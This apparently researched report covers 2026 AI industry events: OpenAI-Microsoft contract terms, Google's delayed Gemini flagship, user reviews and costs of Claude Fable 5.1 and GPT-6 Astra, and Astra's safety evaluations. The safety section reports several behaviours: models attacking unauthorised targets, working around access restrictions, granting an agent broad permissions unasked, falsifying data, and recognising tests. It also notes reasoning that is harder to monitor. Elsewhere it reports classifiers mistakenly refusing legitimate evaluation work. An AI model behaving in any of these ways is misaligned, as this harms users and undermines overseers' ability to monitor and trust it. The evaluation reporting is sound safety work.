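| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap, whatever OpenAI's technical progress |
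| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's sales through other cloud companies | API sales only through Microsoft's Azure until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | All products, on any cloud |

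A formal declaration of AGI would now trigger nothing under the terms the companies have published. The April summary doesn't mention AGI, and it states that OpenAI's payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," which Willison took to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyses the company's business, read it the same way. The summary leaves the research rights unclear, but Brockman told reporters there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore," according to Tech Trenches.

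He said this when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. He did not say yes, and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept," so his remarks were not a formal declaration. They would also have had no effect under the 2025 terms unless OpenAI had made them official and the panel had agreed.

Tech Trenches counted 129 days between the amended agreement and "Welcome to the AGI era." OpenAI had a stronger financial reason to claim AGI under the old contract, because its payments to Microsoft would have ended if the panel had agreed, even though the timing of the remark looks suspicious. The amendment removed that incentive and left the panel with nothing to decide, so Brockman could say that OpenAI had reached AGI without anyone being responsible for checking the claim.

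## Why Google had no new flagship model

Google promised a new flagship for June 2026. By the first week of September it had instead released four smaller models, the latest being Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September. The best-supported explanation is that the larger models it built weren't good enough, especially at coding. A shortage of chips and a slow-moving organisation probably made this harder to fix.

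Google's Gemini 3 briefly overtook competitors in November 2025, according to *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, Reuters, 2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro then led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index by four points, as The Decoder reported in *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. People therefore had good reason to expect the next Pro model to compete for first place.

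### From "next month" to "coming soon"

Google announced the Gemini 3.5 series on 19 May and released the Flash version the same day. Its staff were already using 3.5 Pro. PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* quotes a blog post in which the company said it looked forward to "rolling it out next month."

On 16 July Bloomberg reported that 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, according to Babu's summary for Reuters. Google's public deadline had passed only two weeks earlier, but many people had expected the model at the May conference. Bloomberg's sources blamed the delay on the model's performance. Google replied that it was testing the model with partners and was "productively engaged with the U.S. government," which might suggest that a government review was holding it up, as had happened with GPT-5.6.

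After July, it is hard to tell whether 3.5 Pro was delayed or canceled. On 7 August, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) that Google had "silently canceled" the model and was now promoting Gemini 4. On 3 September, Shao found that Google's website still listed 3.5 Pro as "coming soon." By the end of September, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (Li, 2026) treated the cancellation as a fact. Google had probably already given up on 3.5 Pro by the week that Fable 5.1 and Astra came out, although it was still advertising the model.

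### Coding, and the candidates Google discarded

The evidence on coding is the strongest because part of it is on the record. In May, before the deadline passed, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was "a bit behind" on agentic coding, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues*. He explained that Google lacked the kind of coding product that gives its competitors data from developers.

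The remaining details come from anonymous sources. Google changed Gemini's training data in late June to improve its coding, and one of Bloomberg's sources called the results disappointing. Cai heard that the model still trailed its rivals in internal tests and that, as of August, Google had delayed it by two months. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), a DeepMind employee said Google had neglected agentic coding while it rushed to defend its search business from ChatGPT.

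According to Shao, the Wall Street Journal added that Google had discarded several candidates for 3.5 Pro because they improved too little over Flash. This also rests on unnamed sources, but it makes sense. A Pro model costs more to run, so customers have little reason to choose it unless it is clearly better than Flash.

Google was also making that comparison harder for itself, because Flash kept improving:

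| Released | Model | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55, on an older version of the index |
| Late July | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 52 |
| 13 August | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56 |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 |

The May score (Artificial Analysis, 2026) predates a June change to the index, so the lower July score doesn't mean that the second model was worse. The later scores can be compared with each other, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and its article on 3.8 Flash show. Flash gained seven points in about six weeks, so a Pro candidate that was comfortably ahead of Flash in July could have been level with it by September.

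### Scarce chips and the appeal of Flash

Two of Cai's sources said that limited computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left coding short of resources. Google said on its second-quarter earnings call that its computing capacity remained constrained.

The shortage was partly Google's choice. SemiAnalysis estimated that Google would sell directly to Anthropic more than 20% of the TPUs, its own AI chips, that it shipped between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027. Those sales came too late to take chips from a model due in June, but Google was already renting Anthropic hundreds of thousands of TPUs. Kan and colleagues thought this showed a lack of conviction, since rivals such as Meta kept the option of reclaiming spare capacity for their own research.

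Limited computing capacity helps explain why Flash advanced while Pro stalled. People who spoke to the Journal said Flash models need less computing to modify, so several research teams can try different approaches at once. Each attempt at a Pro model uses much more of that capacity.

Cheap models also suited Google's business. In May, Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026) described a strategy of staying at the frontier while prioritizing models fast and cheap enough for products with billions of users. Pichai called Flash the company's "workhorse" series. These incentives gave Google good reason to keep improving Flash, but they don't explain the missing flagship well, because Google already had them when it promised one in May.

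### The change of leadership at Google DeepMind

On 5 August Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to become chair of the laboratory and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Nolan (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, was taking over. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, two of Gemini's original technical leaders, left to found a company. Alphabet's shares fell 4%.

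The reshuffle came five weeks after Google missed its deadline, so it can't have caused the original delay. Nolan (2026) lists the missed deadlines among the causes of the reshuffle in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. The reshuffle may not have changed much about the model either. Peers argued in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the news meant little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the laboratory day to day, and five of Cai's sources said he had overseen model development for more than a year.

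Earlier departures are a more plausible cause. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, had left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper had left for Anthropic. About half a dozen current and former employees told Axios in July that poor morale was contributing to the delays. Some blamed the poor morale on an April deal that lets the US military use Google's technology. Others were worn out by always being a step behind, which means the delays were also lowering morale.

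Google denied that morale was hurting its models. It said that fewer of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job there accepted. Those figures are relevant, but they don't measure the effect of losing one of the few people who know how to lead a training run.

Google's size also seems to have slowed its progress. Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro* relays Bloomberg's finding that DeepMind, Google Cloud, Android and the consumer product teams had overlapping AI coding projects. Google did try to concentrate the work. The Information reported that by April the company had formed a coding "strike team" that directly involved Kavukcuoglu and co-founder Sergey Brin.

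### How Gemini 3.8 Flash compared with larger models

Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* advertised a model that often approached the performance of more expensive ones. Flash beat Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, and tied Claude Opus 5 at about 74%. Shao reported average costs of $2.36 per task for Flash and $11.84 for Opus. Flash took more steps and wrote more tokens than Opus, but its tokens were so much cheaper that each task cost a fifth as much.

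Flash looks better on DeepSWE than on Artificial Analysis' broader index, where the comparison is closer. Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reported a score of 59 points at an average cost of $0.58 per task. A day later, Astra scored about two points more on the same version of the index but cost $1.67 per task, roughly three times as much.

However, Google was charging half price until the end of the year. At the standard rates the same work would cost about $1.16 per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61 and cost about $0.95, which follows from Artificial Analysis' finding that Astra cost 75% more than Sol:

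$1.67 ÷ 1.75 ≈ $0.95

Without the discount, an OpenAI model that was already available performed slightly better and cost less. Google still had a price advantage over Astra and Fable 5.1, but its advantage over the rest of the market depended on the temporary discount.

The model also cost more to use than its predecessor, 3.7 Flash. The price per token was the same, but the average cost of a task rose from $0.40 to $0.58 because the new model wrote 30% more tokens and took more turns. Google told developers that the model "works harder" and that they could stay on 3.7 Flash if efficiency mattered most.

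Flash was also not always faster in practice. A model that generates text quickly can still take longer to finish a task if it takes more steps. Flash produced about 300 tokens per second, but Artificial Analysis found that it needed 2.5 minutes for an average task, while Fable 5.1 needed 2.1 minutes at medium effort.

Google was most competitive in computer security. On CWE-Bench, an external test of repairing vulnerabilities, the restricted Flash Cyber variant scored 47.2% on its first attempt, compared with 47.8% for a leading frontier model that Google did not name. Google also said its Chrome security team got 2.6 times as many correct repairs from Flash Cyber as from the best commercial models. The CWE-Bench result is better evidence, because Google chose the Chrome comparison itself and published few details about it.

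### What the agent loops did

Google wrote that "long-running agentic loops" had helped to "recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models." In such a loop, AI agents test a model, the results guide changes to it, and the process repeats. This is related to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system improves itself and each better version makes the next improvement easier. Some researchers have long aimed for RSI, while others fear it could produce systems far beyond human control.

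Shao noted that Google had gone further than in its earlier announcements. In May it had described a self-improvement loop for two agents that built and played a game, and in August a loop of three agents that helped train a robotics model. This time it said the loops had refined Gemini itself. Shunyu Yao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the release "one small step for model, one giant leap for RSI."

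The published evidence supports the view that this was a small step. In its announcement, Google doesn't say how much of the improvement came from the loops or how closely people supervised them, and it also credits other innovations, including training on cybersecurity tasks. Google built the model on Gemini 3.7 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), so the loops refined a model that already worked. The three-week gap between the two releases could reflect rapid progress, or a decision to release intermediate versions that Google would once have kept to itself.

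The loops had not yet produced a flagship for Google, either. Shao suggested that small models might be easier to improve this way. That would fit the Journal's account of how much computing power each change to a Pro model requires.

### "Gemini who?"

Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, mocked Google on X that week after his company's Muse Spark 1.3 passed every Google model on the Artificial Analysis index. "I really hate to say it, but…gemini who?" he wrote. Wang had also asked "Gemini who?" in July, when Google released an earlier batch of small models, according to Axios.

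Google's best model on the index, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked tenth. The rank makes the gap look larger than it was, because companies often have several models on the list, and at least three of the nine above Flash were Anthropic's. Flash was about seven points behind Fable 5.1, a respectable result for a cheap model. It was still a steep fall for Google, which had led the same index earlier in the year.

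Google's customers were also getting impatient. Some had begun to doubt that the presumed next flagship, which they called Gemini 4 Pro, would ever come out, according to TechRadar's 8 September article *‘I also want to feel the frontier’*, whose title quotes one of them. TechRadar joked that loyal Gemini users needed "an unusually high tolerance for the word Flash."

A thread on Google's developer forum, *Where is Gemini 3.5 pro?*, shows how one customer coped. He used Astra, through a $20 ChatGPT subscription, for the work that needed the most careful judgement, which was setting up his projects and checking the results. He gave the long-running work to Gemini 3.8 Flash. His choice was partly about money, because he had a large supply of Google credits that would not expire until the following year.

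### Whether the absence mattered

Google could argue that most of its users would never have noticed a new Pro model. It had made 3.5 Flash the worldwide default for AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. Search Engine Journal pointed out that Google never said 3.5 Pro would replace Flash in AI Mode, so the delay did not affect Search answers.

Usage was growing too. In the second quarter of 2026, developers and businesses sent about 22 billion tokens per minute through Google's model APIs, or roughly 32 trillion a day, up from 16 billion per minute in the first quarter and 10 billion in the quarter before. SemiAnalysis called this a slowdown because quarterly growth fell from 60% to 38%. But Google added 6 billion tokens per minute in both quarters, and may have been unable to serve more because it was short of chips.

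Total volume is a weak measure of how much people like a model, though, because many of Google's customers use Gemini as part of a larger contract. OpenRouter lets developers switch easily between many companies' models, and in July no Gemini model was among the ten most used there. That was before the last two Flash releases, but it suggests that Gemini was doing better with customers Google already had than with those who were free to choose.

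Google's financial results are also weak evidence that Gemini was keeping up. Google's cloud revenue grew 82% in the second quarter, but its cloud business also sells Anthropic's Claude models and the chips to run them. Kan and colleagues estimated that Gemini was earning only about $12 billion a year, and they expected sales of outside AI services and TPUs to exceed $190 billion a year by the end of 2027. If those estimates are even roughly right, Google could profit from the AI boom while its own model fell behind.

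The missing flagship did little immediate harm to Search or to Google's income, but it mattered to people who wanted the most capable model for difficult work, and evidently to Google's leaders. In April, Brin had told hundreds of DeepMind employees to move faster, and for months afterwards he kept telling senior staff that they had to catch up with the frontier.

### Gemini 4

Late in September, Kavukcuoglu said at a conference that Gemini 4 was close, as The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* reported. Google announced the first version, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, dropping the Pro label. At first, only a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners could use it, much as in the first stage of Astra's release.

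Google said Argon beat Astra on several coding and office-work benchmarks (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). The same day, Bloomberg reported that some Google employees who had tested Argon found its performance lacking. Google told Bloomberg this was inaccurate, and its head of Gemini products, Tulsee Doshi, told Mills that many employees relied on Argon for their hardest coding and research problems.

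Argon appeared eight weeks after the reshuffle at DeepMind, and Google had been promoting Gemini 4 since before 7 August, so the new leadership probably finished a model that was already well under way. Cancelling 3.5 Pro also looks more sensible now than it did in early September, because Google could put its limited computing power into the next generation instead of a model that barely improved on Flash.

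Google released Argon to the public on 13 October, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon*. That was 15 weeks after the end of June and almost six weeks after Astra's launch. Oberoi (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* that subscribers to Google's AI Pro and Ultra plans could use it in the Gemini app and in Search.

Google set an introductory price for Argon of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with both prices due to double after 30 November. Even the doubled prices were less than half of what Anthropic and OpenAI had charged for their flagships in September. Google also said Argon ranked first on the Vals Index, which tests models on finance, coding, legal and tax work (*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026)). It said its own engineers who used Argon submitted over 35% more code written with agents and had to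 reverse nearly a third fewer changes.

Two more versions followed quickly. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, calling it its strongest model (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*), and opened it to everyone on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Gemini 4 Neon came eight days later. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost.

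*Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis* (Levytam, 2026) reported that Neon cost $3 per million input tokens, which was 50% more than Carbon's introductory price. Neon became the cheaper of the two only on 1 December, when Carbon's discount ended. *Gemini 4 Neon Targets Carbon-Level Reasoning at Lower Cost* (Voss, 2026) gives Neon a score of 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and first place on the company's Coding Agent Index. The 61 isn't comparable with Gemini 3.8 Flash's score, which was two points lower, because Artificial Analysis had replaced several of the tests in between.

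Google's first place in coding was striking because the company had probably abandoned a flagship over its coding. In August, SemiAnalysis had put Google's chances of ever having the best model again at zero. By 26 November, some users on X were calling Neon the best model, and SemiAnalysis admitted that it had been wrong about Gemini's demise.

The firm still thought Neon was overrated. On GDPx, its own benchmark of 206 difficult professional tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%, Carbon 10.9% and Neon 10.1% (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). Safety filters had lowered the OpenAI and Anthropic models' scores, so Google's real deficit on these tasks was probably larger. Even so, Carbon had the highest score of any listed model from outside those two companies.

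## What early users of the two models reported

Early reviewers had no new Google flagship to try, so they mostly compared Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra with each other or with older models. They broadly agreed that Astra was a big step forward at operating a computer, building 3D scenes and working for hours at a time. They disagreed about its writing and design, and several preferred Fable 5.1 for serious programming.

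Latent Space, which had early access to Astra, ran the longest test, using more than 20 billion tokens on engineering projects over about a month. Peter Yang tried Astra for his newsletter, Creator Economy. In *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* (2026), Pawel Jozefiak ran both models on an AI agent he had built for his own work. Simon Willison asked both to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, first in *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican* (2026) and three days later in *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (2026). Katie Parrott summarised tests by her colleagues at Every, a company that publishes newsletters and builds software.

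| Reviewer | Model | Work | Length of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Space | Astra | Internal software tools, a website, training a game-playing AI | About a month |
| Jozefiak | Both | His own AI agent | About a week with Fable 5.1, a few days with Astra |
| Yang | Astra | Games, strategic advice, browser tasks, podcast production | Less than a week |
| Willison | Both | The pelican drawing, then 3D models with Astra | A few minutes per drawing |
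| Every's staff | Both | Writing, consulting work, apps | Not stated |

Reviews like these are good evidence that a model can do something, especially when readers can play the game or open the 3D file themselves. They are much weaker evidence of how often it succeeds, because the reviewers chose the tasks and which results to show. Latent Space disclosed that it was running similar work on Fable and Grok, but wrote about Astra because OpenAI had offered the most generous trial limits. Its enthusiasm therefore doesn't show that Astra was better than Fable.

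### Computer use, 3D work and long jobs

Jozefiak called Astra "a generation ahead at using my computer." His whole agent ran on Anthropic's models and he admitted being a fan of the company, so he was unlikely to prefer Astra out of loyalty to OpenAI. Matthew Berman (2026), another reviewer with early access, thought Astra was on "another level" from GPT-5.6 at controlling a browser, and much faster. Yang gave Astra a photo of himself and had it draw his portrait in a browser version of Microsoft Paint.

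Berman compared Astra with OpenAI's previous model, and only Jozefiak compared Astra directly with Fable 5.1 on this kind of work. His report is useful, but it covers only his own experience on one computer.

Astra was good at 3D work partly because it could operate professional software. Yang used it with Blender, a 3D modelling program, and Godot, a game engine, to make four games without having to learn Blender's complicated interface. He admitted the games were closer to tech demos. Willison (2026) gave Astra a picture of an imaginary Fabergé egg, and in just under 18 minutes it produced a detailed Blender model, which he put online.

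Latent Space's most impressive results came from long projects. It built a dozen internal and personal tools, four of which replaced software it had been paying for. It also trained an AI to play a board game with 10,000 times as many legal moves as Go. One main Astra agent often managed 20 to 50 others, starting and stopping jobs and checking the results. Latent Space concluded that Astra could do the work of a junior AI engineer.

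A model can run for a long time without finishing its task, however. Berman's clone of the city-building game SimCity had been running for five days and was still unfinished when he published his demo. A Pokémon run is more informative because the game has a clear end. Latent Space's launch-day roundup included a tester's report that Astra became Pokémon champion in about 18 hours, compared with about 97 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Sol was running at a higher effort setting.

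Berman and Yang found that Astra tended to stop too early. Almost all of Berman's first tasks ended after about 30 minutes, and he had to write more specific prompts to keep it working. Yang complained that it often explained how to do something instead of doing it. OpenAI acknowledges in its prompting guide, which Yang quotes, that Astra may stop when a user would expect it to make reasonable assumptions and carry on.

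### Writing, design and everyday coding

Astra wrote the first draft of Every's review in one attempt, and Dan Shipper, the company's chief executive, thought Parrott had written it. Berman was less impressed and thought Astra had lost much, but not all, of the "AI smell" of earlier models.

Fable 5.1's writing had also improved. Shipper said the model "actually speaks like a normal person," according to AINews (2026), Latent Space's daily digest. The testing company Vals AI found fewer em dashes and shorter sentences than in Fable 5's writing, but longer answers. On legal research tasks, the average rose from 1,892 words to 2,693.

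On design, Willison preferred all of Astra's pelicans to Sol's best. Berman noticed that Astra often used the same colours as GPT-5.6, especially forest green. Parrott complained that Astra added unnecessary text and interface elements. When her colleague Kieran Klaassen asked for a cosy island, Astra added a guided-breathing exercise.

Fable 5.1 had a similar fault. Jozefiak first called it "talky," then decided the real problem was how much extra work it took on. He quoted another reviewer's complaint that it tended to take the initiative for its own sake.

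Every's staff liked Astra for writing, consulting work and visual prototypes, but kept using Fable 5.1 for complicated apps. Some developers on X also thought Fable's code was closer to being ready to merge into a real project. These opinions fit the independent coding tests, which did not show Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall.

Yang's biggest complaint was about routine work. He keeps his rules for recurring jobs in "skills," files of instructions that the model consults. Astra ignored some of his rules for podcast production, even after he removed outdated and conflicting ones. He hadn't had this problem with Sol or Fable. Berman found Astra highly steerable, but he was adjusting individual prompts, while Yang wanted the model to follow the same rules every time, so both could be right.

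Yang kept Astra for games, strategy and one-off computer tasks, and went back to Sol for most of his routine work. Every's team was split after comparing the two flagships' work side by side. Shipper said the choice depends on what a person values, since someone might prefer an app that needs fewer clicks to a prettier one.

### Praise for Fable 5.1, and mistaken refusals

Shipper called Fable 5.1 the strongest coding model his team had used and said it could handle programming jobs that ran for days. Other developers praised its planning. Jozefiak found it better than Fable 5 at what Fable 5 already did well.

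Some customers struggled to see the difference between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5. The blog post *Fable 5.1* (2026) says the new model was faster and cheaper for its author's work, but the author had trouble naming anything that Fable 5 had been unable to do. This is consistent with the benchmark gains. If the older model already completes someone's usual tasks, they have little chance to notice that a new one is more capable.

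The sharpest complaints were about access. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, said he couldn't finish a planned "v3" evaluation because the safeguards kept rejecting his requests as "reverse engineering." He probably meant ARC-AGI-3, which would explain why Fable 5.1 had no published score on it. Working out a game's hidden rules is a kind of reverse engineering, so a classifier could plausibly make this mistake. Another user, Kyle Russell, said he had set off the cybersecurity safeguards with a "military campaign" metaphor in a conversation about theoretical mathematics.

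Anthropic had promised about 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions in Claude Code, so a few bad experiences don't disprove its claim. Artificial Analysis's test of Fable 5.1 gives a better sense of scale, with substitute Opus models writing about 4% of the output. The share would be higher for someone whose work resembles hacking or biology.

### What the same work costs

Fable 5.1 and Astra have the same headline prices, but cached tokens cost $0.25 per million with Fable 5.1 and $1.00 per million with Astra. An AI agent sends the model its whole conversation again at every step, and the provider can store, or cache, the part the model has already processed and charge less to reread it.

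Suppose an agent takes 100 steps. At each one, it rereads an average of 100,000 cached tokens, receives 2,000 new ones and writes 1,000. At the standard rates in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) and on OpenAI's page for Astra, the job costs:

| Type of token | Amount | Fable 5.1 | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 10 million | $2.50 | $10.00 |
| New input | 0.2 million | $2.00 | $2.00 |
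| Output | 0.1 million | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| **Total** | | **$9.50** | **$17.00** |

To match Fable 5.1's bill, Astra would have to use about 44% fewer tokens of every type:

1 − 9.50 ÷ 17.00 ≈ 0.44

This example leaves out the charge for writing text to the cache. Both companies charge $12.50 per million tokens, although Anthropic charges $20 to keep the text for an hour instead of five minutes. If the agent cached all its new input at the $12.50 rate, each bill would rise by 50 cents and the comparison would barely change.

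Long prompts affect the cost more, because OpenAI doubles its input and cache prices and charges 1.5 times as much for output when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. If every step in the example exceeded that threshold, the same number of tokens would cost $31.50 on Astra. Anthropic has no such surcharge for Fable 5.1. Without cached text, the two models cost the same per token.

Astra often used far fewer tokens than Fable 5.1. Jozefiak saw this in his logs when he ran both models at the same effort settings. On Artificial Analysis' revised Intelligence Index, Astra tied with Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task. But the cache price could cancel much of Astra's advantage for customers whose agents reread a lot of text, so they have reason to test both models on their own work.

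The effort setting can matter more than the choice of model. At low effort, Willison's pelican drawing cost about 10 cents on Fable 5.1 and 9.55 cents on Astra. Fable 5.1 also charged about 10 cents at medium effort, but $1.83 at extra high and $3.30 at maximum. The maximum-effort drawing was the best he had seen from an Anthropic model, but it took almost 14 minutes and used 33 times as many output tokens as the medium one.

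This also helps explain why users disagreed about whether Fable 5.1 was cheaper than Fable 5. Jozefiak cited several people who measured 25% to 50% more token use on the same jobs, and one who reported three times as much. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1 at maximum effort wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens as Fable 5, which made each task 20% more expensive despite the cheaper cache. Anthropic's estimate of a 25% saving is therefore a poor guide for anyone using that setting.

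Latent Space's claim that Astra cost $6 an hour also needs care. It multiplied a speed of 33 tokens per second by the output price:

33 × 3,600 × $50 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $5.94

That covers only a single agent's output. In the worked example, output accounts for less than a third of Astra's bill, so an agent with the same mix of tokens would cost about $20 an hour in total. Latent Space often ran dozens at once. Its whole trial would have cost at least $20,000 at standard prices, even if all 20 billion tokens had been cached, so few customers could repeat it.

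### Subscription limits

Most of these prices don't apply directly to subscribers, who pay a fixed monthly fee for a limited allowance. Jozefiak pointed out that Anthropic's cheaper cache didn't help them. Their limits stayed the same, so a model that needed more tokens used up their weekly allowance faster.

Anthropic set its current rules for subscribers' access to Fable in July. It had planned to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions because it was short of computing capacity, but *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) argues that competition from GPT-5.6 Sol made that plan untenable. Instead, subscribers to Anthropic's Max plans, which cost $100 or $200 a month, can spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable models. The cheaper Pro plan doesn't include Fable, and Anthropic's help pages say Pro customers have to buy usage credits to use it. OpenAI, by contrast, let people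 on its $20 plan use Astra in Work and Codex.

Jozefiak found that Codex has both a five-hour and a weekly usage limit. He had believed that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, set no five-hour limit. He also found that Astra uses up the allowance twice as fast as its predecessor. OpenAI estimated that its $200 plan allowed between 100 and 900 Astra messages every five hours. Jozefiak could work hard for about five days before waiting two for a reset, and he still got more done than with Fable.

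The Chinese technology blogger 赛博禅心 (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra全量发布！比Fable更快、更好、更省钱*, reported a much wider gap. On $200 plans from both companies, Fable 5.1 used about 30% of the weekly allowance per hour and Astra about 6%. At those rates, a subscriber would reach the Fable cap in just over three hours and the Astra cap in almost 17. These figures come from one person's use and reflect the size of each company's allowance as well as the models' efficiency.

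One X user called Fable 5.1 "literally unusable" because of its usage limits, but the developer Theo Browne said he was "not seeing this at all" and had used only 14% of a weekly Fable allowance. He estimated that using a full five-hour limit took up about 38% of the weekly allowance, so fewer than three such sessions would exhaust it. Whether someone hit the limit probably depended mostly on the effort setting and how many agents they ran.

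After Astra came out, OpenAI offered usage resets to customers who were still waiting for it. 赛博禅心 reported that Anthropic also reset its customers' Fable limits after the Astra launch, but had announced a cut to everyone's limits for mid-September.

Anthropic later cut its token prices. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Fable 5.1's successor at $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cached text, which would reduce the $9.50 job to $7.60. Anthropic still didn't include Fable in the Pro plan's allowance. According to OpenAI's help pages, OpenAI kept Astra at its original price and offered another model, GPT-6 Sol, at a fifth of Astra's rates.

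## Safety objections to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model," and reported at the same time that its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. An aligned model does what people intend and stays within the limits they set. The difficulty of monitoring Astra weakens the claim that it is aligned, because overseers rely partly on a model's written reasoning to tell whether it is behaving well or has merely noticed that it is being tested.

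### The tests behind "most aligned"

OpenAI's best-known alignment test, which it developed after the Hugging Face break-in, uses the hardest ExploitGym tasks with customer safeguards switched off. In each task, a model must attack an assigned target to retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI planted a second flag in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack, so a model that couldn't solve the assigned task could cheat by going after the second flag.

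At launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort. Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of cases, so it nearly always failed without using the planted flag. OpenAI had penalised cheating in training but said it had not built training exercises around planted flags. If so, Astra applied a general lesson to an unfamiliar situation, which is the aim of alignment training.

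The test is narrow, though. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that results from two planted services in one kind of cyber task are weak evidence about other work. A score of zero also does not rule out rare failures. If a model has no failures in *n* independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, or about 1% after 300 runs.

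The computer-use safety test covers more ordinary work, such as email, messaging and sales software. OpenAI chose tasks likely to cause mistakes, with ambiguous instructions or confusing permissions, and measured how often a model caused harm such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak.

| Model | Misaligned outcomes | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | Not given |
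| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |

Auto-review is a second OpenAI model that checks risky commands and can block them. Without it, Sol's failure rate is about nine times Astra's, but with it the ratio falls to about 2.4. The first column compares the models themselves reasonably well, because OpenAI ran them all in the same simple harness. It doesn't measure how often the finished products cause harm, and the tasks were deliberately difficult, so every rate is higher than it would be in everyday use.

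This was also the only alignment test in the launch post with scores for another company's models. OpenAI's claim to have the world's most aligned model therefore rested on comparing Astra with three Claude models on a test OpenAI had designed. The evidence that Astra was better aligned than Sol is much stronger, because Astra did better on many different tests.

When Astra ran into a warning or an access restriction, it still looked for another way to finish the task in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had a monitor flag bad behaviour. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73. In one flagged case, Astra set up a recurring agent with far broader permissions than the job required, without asking first.

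### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got a worse result from a similar test. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. No real project was harmed.

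Clear instructions evidently made a large difference, but people often forget to state limits that seem obvious to them. The result is also hard to interpret because Astra frequently wrote that its surroundings might be fake, and the institute didn't know whether it would have acted the same way if it had believed they were real. In a separate test, the institute found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted.

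Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol in 36 of 100. That is a huge improvement, but it also shows how a small test can miss a rare fault. At Astra's rate, the chance of seeing no falsification in 300 runs would be:

(1 − 0.0017)^300 ≈ 0.60

Apollo also found mentions of being tested in 41.1% of Astra's samples at extra-high effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. Because of these mentions, and because it had only three days for the work, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

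### Why Astra was harder to monitor

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) explains that an automated monitor can read this text and flag anything suspicious. Developers reward the final result and don't directly supervise the reasoning, so the reasoning may reveal an intention to misbehave that the model has learned to keep out of its answers.

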